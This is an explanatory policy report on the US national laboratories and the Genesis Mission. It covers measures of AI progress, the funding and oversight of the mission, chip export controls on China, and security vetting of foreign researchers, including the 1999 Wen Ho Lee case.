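# US National Laboratories, AI Acceleration and Competition with China: Research Policy, Export Controls and Safety Oversight

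## What are the US national laboratories, and why does faster AI progress matter to them?

The US national laboratories are 17 research institutions that belong to the Department of Energy (DOE). Their staff design the country's nuclear warheads, operate particle accelerators and research reactors, study batteries, genomes and power grids, and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Contractors manage all but one of the laboratories.

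In November 2025 President Trump put the laboratories at the centre of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The government also limits which AI chips Chinese buyers can get, tests the most capable AI models, and has had an agreement with Beijing since September 2026 to talk about AI. These efforts draw on some of the same people, machines and secrets, so progress on one can set back another. For instance, opening laboratory data to more researchers and companies may speed up a discovery, but it also creates more opportunities for spying.

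### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

Ten of the 17 laboratories report to the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. They include Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley in California. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, report to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE. The remaining four work mainly on nuclear energy, renewable energy, fossil fuels and the clean-up of old weapons sites.

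Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of a warhead, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so these laboratories have to rely on computer simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear blast to judge whether an ageing warhead would still work. They buy supercomputers to run these simulations. Much of what they know is secret by law, and many of their staff need security clearances.

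Science laboratories are more open. Their researchers publish, and many of their visitors work for other organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* briefing describes "user facilities" at these sites, which are large shared instruments, such as X-ray sources, that researchers funded by other agencies or private companies can also use. The two kinds of laboratory overlap somewhat. Oak Ridge began as part of the atomic bomb project and still does classified work, and Livermore publishes a good deal of ordinary science.

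### Who owns them and who runs them

The government owns a typical laboratory's site and equipment and pays for its research, while a contractor employs the scientists and manages the laboratory day to day. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which is run by federal employees, according to a list from the laboratories' directors (NLDC, 2021).

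According to Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, the government uses contractors because they are not bound by federal limits on pay and hiring and can therefore recruit people whom a government department could not. A contract runs for up to five years, but the agency can renew it after a review, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Contractors earn fairly small fees, which DOE says average less than 3.5% of a laboratory's annual operating costs, and less than 1% at the Office of Science sites.

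A contractor also has access to information that an ordinary supplier does not, including other companies' proprietary data. In return, Gallo notes, the laboratory must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use this access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability. These rules long predate the AI boom, but they matter now that the laboratories' partners include companies that compete fiercely with one another.

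Congress has never been fully comfortable with this arrangement. The Government Accountability Office, its auditor, put DOE's contract management on its list of high-risk areas in the early 1990s, and the NNSA's major contracts and projects were still on it in 2025. In 2004 Los Alamos shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. Three think tanks from across the political spectrum argued in 2013 that DOE was instead supervising its contractors too closely. They said hundreds of site-office staff were second-guessing decisions that laboratory managers should make, which threw away the flexibility that justified the model. Both complaints matter to any plan to bring in AI quickly, because the laboratories would need flexibility to move fast and supervision to keep secret work secure.

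### What the laboratories have, and what they lack

Of everything the national laboratories have, classified nuclear knowledge is the hardest for AI companies to replace. If a chatbot gives a fluent answer to a question about warhead design, someone has to judge whether it is correct, and almost nobody at an AI company may lawfully know. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page lists adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to get dangerous help from a model, among the department's tasks. The testing covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks against the power grid.

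The laboratories also own X-ray sources, neutron sources and fusion experiments that no AI company has reason to build. These instruments matter because a model can propose a new alloy or catalyst, but someone still has to make and measure it. Decades of work on these machines have produced scientific data that never reached the public internet, where language models get most of their training text. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page describes the mission's platform, which is meant to connect these facilities and datasets with supercomputers and AI systems.

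The largest concentrations of AI chips are outside the national laboratories. El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts, according to the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts the biggest operational AI site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Power is only a rough measure for this comparison, because El Capitan has to do high-precision arithmetic that physics needs and AI training mostly does not, but that difference is unlikely to account for the whole thirtyfold gap.

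The laboratories also do not make frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others make those. These models are the most important new instrument in science, but the laboratories are only customers for them, or partners if they negotiate well, and do not control their prices or release dates.

### How fast AI is moving

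"AI acceleration" can mean that the best models now improve faster than they did a few years ago, and the evidence for this is good. The term also has a stronger meaning, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research even faster.

The best-known measure of AI progress is task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this figure at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. By those estimates, the figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March cut the recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*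 (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a longer doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR says its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with its GPT-6 Astra. Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) that the top score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

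A third measure comes from Anthropic (September 2026), which reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work, which is a reason to treat the number as rough.

Epoch's index shows no clear sign that AI progress has become a self-sustaining loop, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Such a loop should make the index rise faster and faster, but from GPT-5 to Astra it rose at about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up once, in 2024, and kept roughly the same pace since.

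Closer looks at the research itself suggest the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a human to step in. This evidence doesn't rule out the loop. Most of the rise in Anthropic's figure happened within six months, and any effect on the next generation of models might not show yet.

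Faster AI progress makes it harder for the national laboratories to plan. Livermore's El Capitan took about five years to go from a signed contract in 2019 to full service. The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a model evaluated in March 2026. The laboratories plan computers five years ahead and budgets two years ahead, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do when a new machine arrives, and recent guesses would have been badly wrong. Faster progress also leaves less time to check whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

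### Why chips became the lever against China

A country that wants to stay ahead in AI could try to restrict the flow of ideas, people, data or hardware. Ideas spread through published papers, people change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset or a finished model across a border in minutes. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and customs officers can inspect shipments.

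The supply chain is also unusually narrow. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. American software and tools are used throughout the chain, which lets the US government apply its rules to foreign factories. In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed the first broad limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised them repeatedly since.

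This policy is a bet that compute, the processing power used to train and run models, will continue to determine who has the best AI. The bet is reasonable given how much developers spend on compute, but Chinese companies may limit the policy's effect by renting chips in other countries, smuggling them, or getting more out of the ones they have.

### Who does what in Washington

No single agency is in charge of all this. The main bodies and their roles stood as follows in early December 2026.

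| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy (DOE) | Owns and funds the laboratories; leads the Genesis Mission |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in DOE | Looks after the nuclear stockpile and oversees the three weapons laboratories |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Writes and enforces export controls, including those on chips |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department | Tests frontier models, under voluntary agreements with their developers |
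| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Defense Department | Gathers signals intelligence, protects classified networks and advises on the security of AI systems |
| White House | Issues executive orders and coordinates the agencies |
| Congress | Passes laws, sets budgets and questions the agencies |

The Commerce Department therefore houses both the office that restricts AI exports and the one that tests AI models. The testing office has little power of its own because nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Meanwhile, authority has been moving towards the White House. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump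 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### "Super intelligence"

The phrase "super intelligence" in those two names is official policy. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, had reported the plan a week earlier. The order's justification is that today's systems far exceed what the inventors of the old term imagined. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the order's text, adds another motive, a wish to improve the public image of a technology that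 many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes humans at essentially every mental task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the two terms could be confused. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that in federal documents SI has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would include a spam filter.

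The order did not change existing laws, regulations or contracts, or impose any duty on private companies. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt. A broader or narrower definition could change which products existing AI laws cover, so this is the part of the order that might have real effects.

Agencies have still moved quickly. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became CAISSI. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Later that month Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed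 companies, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission gave no immediate details, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding rule could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate what people say.

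## What is the Genesis Mission, and who pays for and directs it?

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order he signed on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

That comparison suits the laboratories' history better than it suits the programme. IFP, a think tank that wants the mission to succeed, points out in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis started with 26. Anyone could tell whether the bomb worked. IFP wants DOE to set targets specific enough to check, and Congress to pay for them and hold the department to account.

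DOE's headline goal for the mission, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, is much vaguer and does not appear in the order. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) cites a DOE press release for it. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary for science who directs the mission, applies the goal to the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), an enthusiastic account of one of his talks. That total includes companies' spending on their own research, which DOE does not control.

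Scientific productivity also has no agreed measure. DOE could count papers or patents, but AI can make both easier to write without making them more useful. At the same event, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to tie success to any single result.

### Who is in charge

The order splits authority between two officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright must build and run the mission's shared computing platform and set priorities within DOE. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through a White House committee, the National Science and Technology Council. The order lets Wright hand daily operations to a political appointee, and he chose Gil. LLNL (2026), a slide deck from Lawrence Livermore, lists the laboratory's Brian Spears as technical director and Argonne's Rick Stevens as his deputy.

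In practice, most of the work falls to DOE. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note in their legal analysis, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, that DOE is the only department with specific tasks, and they call the coordination between agencies "more aspirational". They also stress that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal powers. Kratsios can ask NASA or the Pentagon to join, but he has no budget to fund their participation.

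Officials do not describe the mission's leadership consistently. NASA says the White House science office leads it, while journalists usually describe DOE as the leader. This has mattered little while agencies were volunteering, but it could matter more if funding becomes scarce and they disagree about which projects to drop.

### Which deadlines DOE met

DOE published its first 26 scientific challenges in February 2026, and the list reached 33 in July, when other agencies joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The order contains seven dated tasks, and the dates below count from the day Trump signed it.

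| Due | Task | What happened by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Energy Secretary sends the science adviser at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 in February |
| About 22 February | Science adviser and other agencies expand the list | The expanded list came out on 22 July |
| 22 February | DOE identifies available computing resources | Internal task; the order requires no publication |
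| 24 March | DOE picks its first datasets and models, and plans how to add more securely | Internal task; the order requires no publication |
| 22 July | DOE reviews robotic laboratories | Internal task; the order requires no publication |
| 21 August | DOE seeks to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge | Weapons officials announced a demonstration in June; DOE showed a video in July |
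| 24 November | DOE sends the president its first annual report | The order requires no publication |

DOE produced a list of challenges roughly on time and the government-wide version about five months late. Outsiders cannot easily check the internal tasks.

The August deadline is the most important one, and DOE can reasonably claim to have met it. In June the NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its staff developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) calls the vehicle the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and says the approach made the schedule much shorter and lowered the cost. This is the agency's account of its own work, and the finished vehicle does not show how much of the savings came from AI rather than 3D printing.

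A month later DOE showed the platform at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a pre-recorded video that played after several delays and left some of the audience disappointed. The director of the Savannah River laboratory said he was looking forward to using the platform "as it emerges", which suggests it was not yet in general use. But the order only told DOE to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, as far as its funding allowed, and DOE met the deadline by that standard. The evidence does not show that researchers had a finished platform by 21 August.

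### How the platform would work

DOE aims to link four stages of research that scientists now mostly carry out separately: preparing data, training models on it, having AI agents plan the next step, and running the experiment. The results then become new data.

Data preparation is slow because laboratories have decades of measurements in different formats, often with incomplete notes on how they were made. The order calls for digitization, common standards and a record of where each dataset came from. Gil told FedScoop in November 2026 (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*) that putting a dataset on a website does not make it ready for AI. Teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard by then, but he said a huge amount of work remained.

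Researchers can then use the data to train scientific foundation models, which are large models they can adapt to many tasks within a field. Much of the training data would come from simulations. A supercomputer may need days to simulate a reactor or a new material, but a model trained on thousands of these simulations can estimate the result of a new one almost instantly. The estimate is less reliable when the new case is unlike anything in the training data, so researchers still need to check promising results with the full simulation.

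An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps. On the Genesis platform, it might search a dataset, choose a simulation, run it and propose an experiment. A researcher signs in, picks a commercial or DOE model through a "Model Access Gateway" and connects it to the laboratories' tools. The connections follow open standards, so teams can add their own tools. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the whole system as among "the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". Letting people from many institutions sign in with a single identity has been one of the hardest problems so far. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said it was both a technical and an administrative challenge.

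The last stage needs machines that can do experiments with little human help. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has one called AMP2, an automated system for studying microbes that live without oxygen. Industry uses such microbes to make chemicals and fuels. PNNL says AMP2 would fit into OPAL, a network of automated laboratories at four DOE sites.

1. Researchers write software that translates between instruments whose data formats do not match.
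2. AI models interpret the measurements, including streams from several instruments at once.
3. Agents propose the next experiments.
4. Robots carry them out, and the measurements go back to the models.

The laboratory has commissioned AMP2, so the equipment for the fourth step exists. The translation software was still a goal when PNNL described the project. PNNL expects the wider Genesis system to compress years of work into months, weeks or even hours. A useful test would compare how long AMP2 takes to find a microbe with a given trait with and without the agents, and count false leads as well as successes. At a think tank in February, Gil described a future in which research moves a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Nobody has measured a speedup close to that across a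 whole research project on the platform.

### The first 297 projects

DOE opened its main competition for research teams in March 2026, with $293 million to spend on the 26 challenges. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, small teams would get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams several times as much for three years. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil called the response a record for the department, about two and a half times the next largest. He later put the number of proposals at more than 5,000.

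In July the Department of Energy picked 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies are much more common as partners than as leaders, with 157 taking part. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

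The Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones in October. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 grants, one more than the sum of the announced batches. First-year spending on these grants is $434 million, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which takes the figure from Science News. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a "digital twin" of its SPARC fusion device, a simulation that engineers can use to test settings before trying them on the real machine. A team led by MIT will use AI to speed up calculations of how quarks behave.

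A few of the projects have targets that outsiders could check. For example, researchers led by Northeastern University want an AI agent to help run a particle accelerator in Michigan and add hundreds of hours of operation a year. The accelerator's staff presumably log those hours already, so it should be clear by the end of the grant whether the agent helped.

Most of the portfolio is too new to judge. The small teams that DOE selected in late July have nine months, so their results are due around spring 2027 at the earliest.

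### Who pays

The headline sums for the Genesis Mission mix money that DOE has awarded with promises and donated services. DOE's early awards are the most certain part. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in December 2025 DOE announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne. Congress had also given DOE $150 million for scientific AI models in a budget law passed before the order.

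The largest sum is the $5 billion that other federal agencies have committed. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts more than 15 agencies, while FedScoop counted 20. The Pentagon said it was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, announced over $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets.

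These commitments may not all be additional money. *NSF National Science Board and politics* (2026), a post on a science blog, describes the sceptical view that the mission has no new money and relabels spending that agencies had already planned. The blogger claims no inside knowledge and also gives the favourable view. The sceptics have a point about the Pentagon's share, because most of it depends on a 2027 budget that Congress had not passed by early December. An agency can also count towards Genesis a project that it would have funded anyway. Separating the new money from the old would require a list of what each agency had planned before it joined.

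Companies and other partners have pledged $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time, access to models and "tokens", the units of text that AI companies charge for. In July the total was just over $800 million, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) cited Google's $40 million in tokens and cloud credits as an example. A donated token is worth its full price to a laboratory that would otherwise have bought it, but costs the company less to supply. The donations also let companies introduce thousands of scientists to their products. The help can still be useful, but laboratories cannot use cloud credits to pay a technician or repair an X-ray source.

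The mission needs Congress for those things. The White House asked for $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for a DOE office covering AI and quantum computing, and both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that would cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. That is well under half the White House's request for the new office alone, although the two figures cover different sets of activities.

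Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission and that he had no higher priority than winning over Congress. He also wants a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent, since a later president could cancel an executive order.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and a stopgap law was funding DOE and its laboratories at 2026 levels until 11 December. Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills by the end of November, partly because of a dispute about paying for the war with Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News's *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable.

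The White House had asked for a stopgap that could last until 31 March. Such a delay would let the Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, rewrite the spending bills. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, highlights some of the exceptions to 2026 funding levels that the White House requested for the stopgap period, including a moon programme and submarines, but not Genesis.

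### Is other research losing money?

Many scientists fear that DOE will pay for Genesis by cutting its other research, and the department's budget request gives them good reason. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than in 2026, and describes Genesis as a primary focus within that smaller total. Basic Energy Sciences, which funds materials and chemistry research, would lose 20% of its funding, according to AIP. The overall cut is close to the $1.2 billion that the White House wanted for the new AI and quantum office, though this does not prove that officials moved the money from one to the other.

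Cho, a physics journalist, reported soon after the order that observers expected the Office of Science to shrink as DOE's priorities changed. One, who asked not to be named, told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science." Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of a larger research portfolio and cannot replace what agencies such as the NSF do.

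Gil told Congress in December 2025 that DOE's new offices would complement basic research, and in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Universities lead most of the Genesis projects, so much of the money still reaches academic scientists. The Office of Science also kept its budget at about $8.2 billion in 2026, so Genesis did not coincide with an overall cut that year.

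Some researchers can still lose out when the total is flat. AIP reported that over $250 million of the July awards came out of DOE's own budget. Unless other parts of the department covered all of that, the Office of Science could have spent some of it on something else. Researchers whose work has no use for AI would then have fewer grants to apply for, though a chemist who wins a Genesis grant may be no worse off.

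Existing commitments make the pressure on grants worse. In high energy physics, for example, slides from the Department of Energy (2026) show that research took 35% of the $1.235 billion budget for 2026, and the rest went to running facilities and building new ones. Only about 30% of the research money, or roughly $130 million, reached universities. DOE cannot easily stop paying for a half-built detector, so any cuts are likely to fall on grants. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* claims that a third of the nuclear physicists whose grants expire in 2026 will not have them renewed, because of a general cut and a further 10% that DOE is redirecting to AI. This claim comes from a software vendor's blog and would need checking against DOE's award records.

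Genesis is probably diverting some money from other research within DOE, but the amount is unknown. The 2027 budget request is a much larger threat to other research, though Congress had not accepted it. DOE could settle the argument about 2026 by publishing how much each programme spent on renewing ordinary grants before and after Genesis began.

### What companies get

The order requires DOE to write standard partnership agreements that cover who may use which data, how partners share models, and who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. The work must "maximize public benefit" and keep federal research secure. DOE must also vet everyone who uses the platform, which raises difficult questions about foreign researchers. The order sets a deadline for the demonstration but not for these requirements. DOE had named 24 corporate partners by the end of December 2025.

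Under the known terms, teams usually keep ownership of what they invent and the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk. Federal research contracts often work this way because companies are more willing to develop an idea when they own it. Approved companies can also sign in to the platform. According to the July announcement, every winning team will get access to AI agents, industry models and DOE's supercomputers.

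The terms on data are harder to judge than those on inventions, and they may matter more. An AI company would gain a lot from decades of unpublished measurements that its rivals lack. If it trains a commercial model on them, DOE cannot take the knowledge back when the partnership ends. The agreement therefore has to state in advance whether the company may use the data only to serve the laboratory or also to improve its own products. The order leaves that choice to DOE.

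Soon after the order came out, Sokhansanj and Arnold pointed out that it did not settle who could use the platform, how DOE would vet users, or whether access would extend beyond national security work. DOE has since partly answered the last question by choosing many university projects on ordinary science.

The critics' strongest complaint, raised in the blog post on the NSF, is that Genesis could take money from academic and laboratory research and send it to AI companies whose valuations far exceed the entire budget of the Office of Science. So far the companies appear to be contributing more than they receive, at least when their services are valued at the prices they set. That could change once the free credits run out and laboratories have built their work around particular products.

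### When a supplier falls out with the government

Anthropic was one of the mission's first corporate partners, and Broadband Breakfast still listed it as a partner on 27 February 2026. By then the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The dispute led to a government-wide ban on its technology, and Anthropic sued the administration. In March, FedScoop reported that the company was missing from the list of collaborators on the Genesis website.

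A DOE spokesperson said that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, "as directed by President Trump". DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about Anthropic's role in Genesis, and Anthropic did not comment. It is therefore unclear how many laboratory projects had to stop or change models, or what DOE decided after the review. The review began with a dispute in another department, and the spokesperson mentioned no fault in the laboratories' work with Anthropic's models.

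When a laboratory has to drop a model, scientists who have spent months learning where it makes mistakes have to start again with another, and they may be unable to reproduce their earlier results. The gateway that DOE showed in July should make switching easier, since researchers can pick a different model without a new purchase. But they can't learn from the gateway whether the replacement is as good at their task.

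The episode also makes the industry pledges look less secure. A company that leaves may take its tokens and computing time with it, and the $2.5 billion total depends on partners who want to stay on good terms with the government. They might hesitate to limit how officials use their models, or to tell DOE that a project is unsafe, if doing so could get them excluded from every federal agency. DOE could reduce this risk by requiring teams to test a second supplier's model before they depend on the first, though that would take time and money.

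### What safety checks the order requires

The order does not require anyone to test an AI model or agent for safety before it starts work in a laboratory. Its protections are about security, and require DOE to protect classified information, check its supply chain, follow federal cybersecurity standards and vet the platform's users. DOE could follow all of these rules and an agent could still propose a chemical mixture that explodes, or a change to a virus that helps it spread.

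DOE does some testing of its own. Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that the mission had used "red teams" and "blue teams" from the first day. The red team attacks the system with AI, the blue team defends it, and they use what they learn to improve it. This is valuable because the platform will be an obvious target for spies. But it mainly tests whether an outsider can break in, and reveals much less about what an agent might do wrong while working for an authorised scientist.

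The gap is most worrying in biology. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. An earlier order, from May 2025, had directed the White House to replace the federal policy on such research and update the rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Neither was ready when Trump launched Genesis, although two agencies had stopped funding some of the riskiest experiments. The two lawyers see the mission as a good opportunity to finish both. They also note that federal rules clearly cover research the government pays for, but may not cover a private scientist who uses a federal model in a company laboratory.

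Existing laboratory safety rules still apply to experiments that an agent suggests, and a human supervisor can refuse to run them. That protection will weaken if the platform runs far more experiments than people can review one by one, because the supervisor will have to rely on the agent's own summary or on automatic checks. The order does not ask DOE to develop such checks.

Gil has acknowledged that many people in AI worry about scaling these systems up quickly, but he expects results in fusion and quantum computing to change their minds. Good results would show that the systems are useful, but not that they are safe. The Commerce Department's testing centre examines some commercial models, but the order does not require those tests for joining Genesis. DOE could probably add that requirement without a new law, since it runs the gateway researchers use to get their models.

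## How do the laboratories keep research from China, and what does that cost?

The laboratories' security rules limit who can use the data that the Genesis Mission aims to share more widely. Some protect particular information, such as a warhead design. Others restrict scientists based on their citizenship or employer. Most of the argument about China is over this second kind, because the rules on classified information already exclude nearly all foreigners.

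### How a Chinese scientist could join

Suppose a Chinese citizen who is not a US permanent resident has just finished a doctorate at an American university. She wants to spend a year at Argonne training an AI model to predict how battery materials age. The project is unclassified, and the team plans to publish its results.

Classification would not stop her from working on a battery project, which should contain no information about nuclear weapons design. American law treats that information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and people need a security clearance to see it. The government gives clearances almost exclusively to US citizens, so she could not follow her colleagues onto a classified project later.

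Export controls might affect her even if she never leaves Illinois. The law treats showing controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so Argonne might need a licence before giving her certain software or equipment designs. Research that the team is free to publish is generally exempt, but a battery company's confidential data may not be. DOE has separate rules for nuclear power technology, so she could need the department's authorisation if the team moved on to reactors.

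The laboratory would also have to vet her. DOE calls a stay of more than 30 days an assignment and a shorter one a visit. China is on DOE's list of sensitive countries, so she would normally face an "indices check", in which the FBI and the intelligence agencies search their records for crimes or signs of espionage. The check could expose a known spy, but it reveals little about a 27-year-old with no record. DOE announced new operating directives for the laboratories in August 2026 (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*), so some procedures may have changed.

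Since 2019 the Department of Energy has barred laboratory staff from joining foreign talent programmes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Governments use such programmes to pay scientists abroad to share their expertise or move home. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Plan.

Her old professor in Beijing is a harder case. DOE has no general ban on writing papers with Chinese scientists, but in July 2026 the NSF decided to stop the scientists it funds from working with nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees, according to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026). An NSF-funded colleague on her team could presumably still work with her, because Argonne would employ her, but that colleague could not bring in the professor.

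### Los Alamos in 1999

Much of the suspicion around Chinese scientists at the laboratories goes back to a case from the 1990s. In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document describing features of the W88, an advanced American submarine warhead. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported the suspected theft.

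That May a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons over several decades. US intelligence agencies had reviewed the evidence that spring and agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its programme. But they also credited published research, contacts with American scientists and China's own work, and could not say how much each had helped. They had not seen China deploy any new nuclear weapon as a result. Stanford scholars later criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and weak inferences.

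Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling secret information but never charged him with espionage. He spent about nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count. The government dropped the rest, and the judge apologised to him. Lee had copied weapons codes to an unsecured computer and to portable tapes. Investigators never found some of the tapes, which he said he had destroyed. The copying was a serious breach of security, but nobody has proved that China received the tapes or that Lee was the source of the W88 information.

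Congress created the NNSA later in 1999, partly because of the scandal. Some Asian American academics urged colleagues not to apply for jobs at the laboratories, so the laboratories may have lost recruits because of the affair. A ban on Chinese citizens would not have applied to Lee, who was an American.

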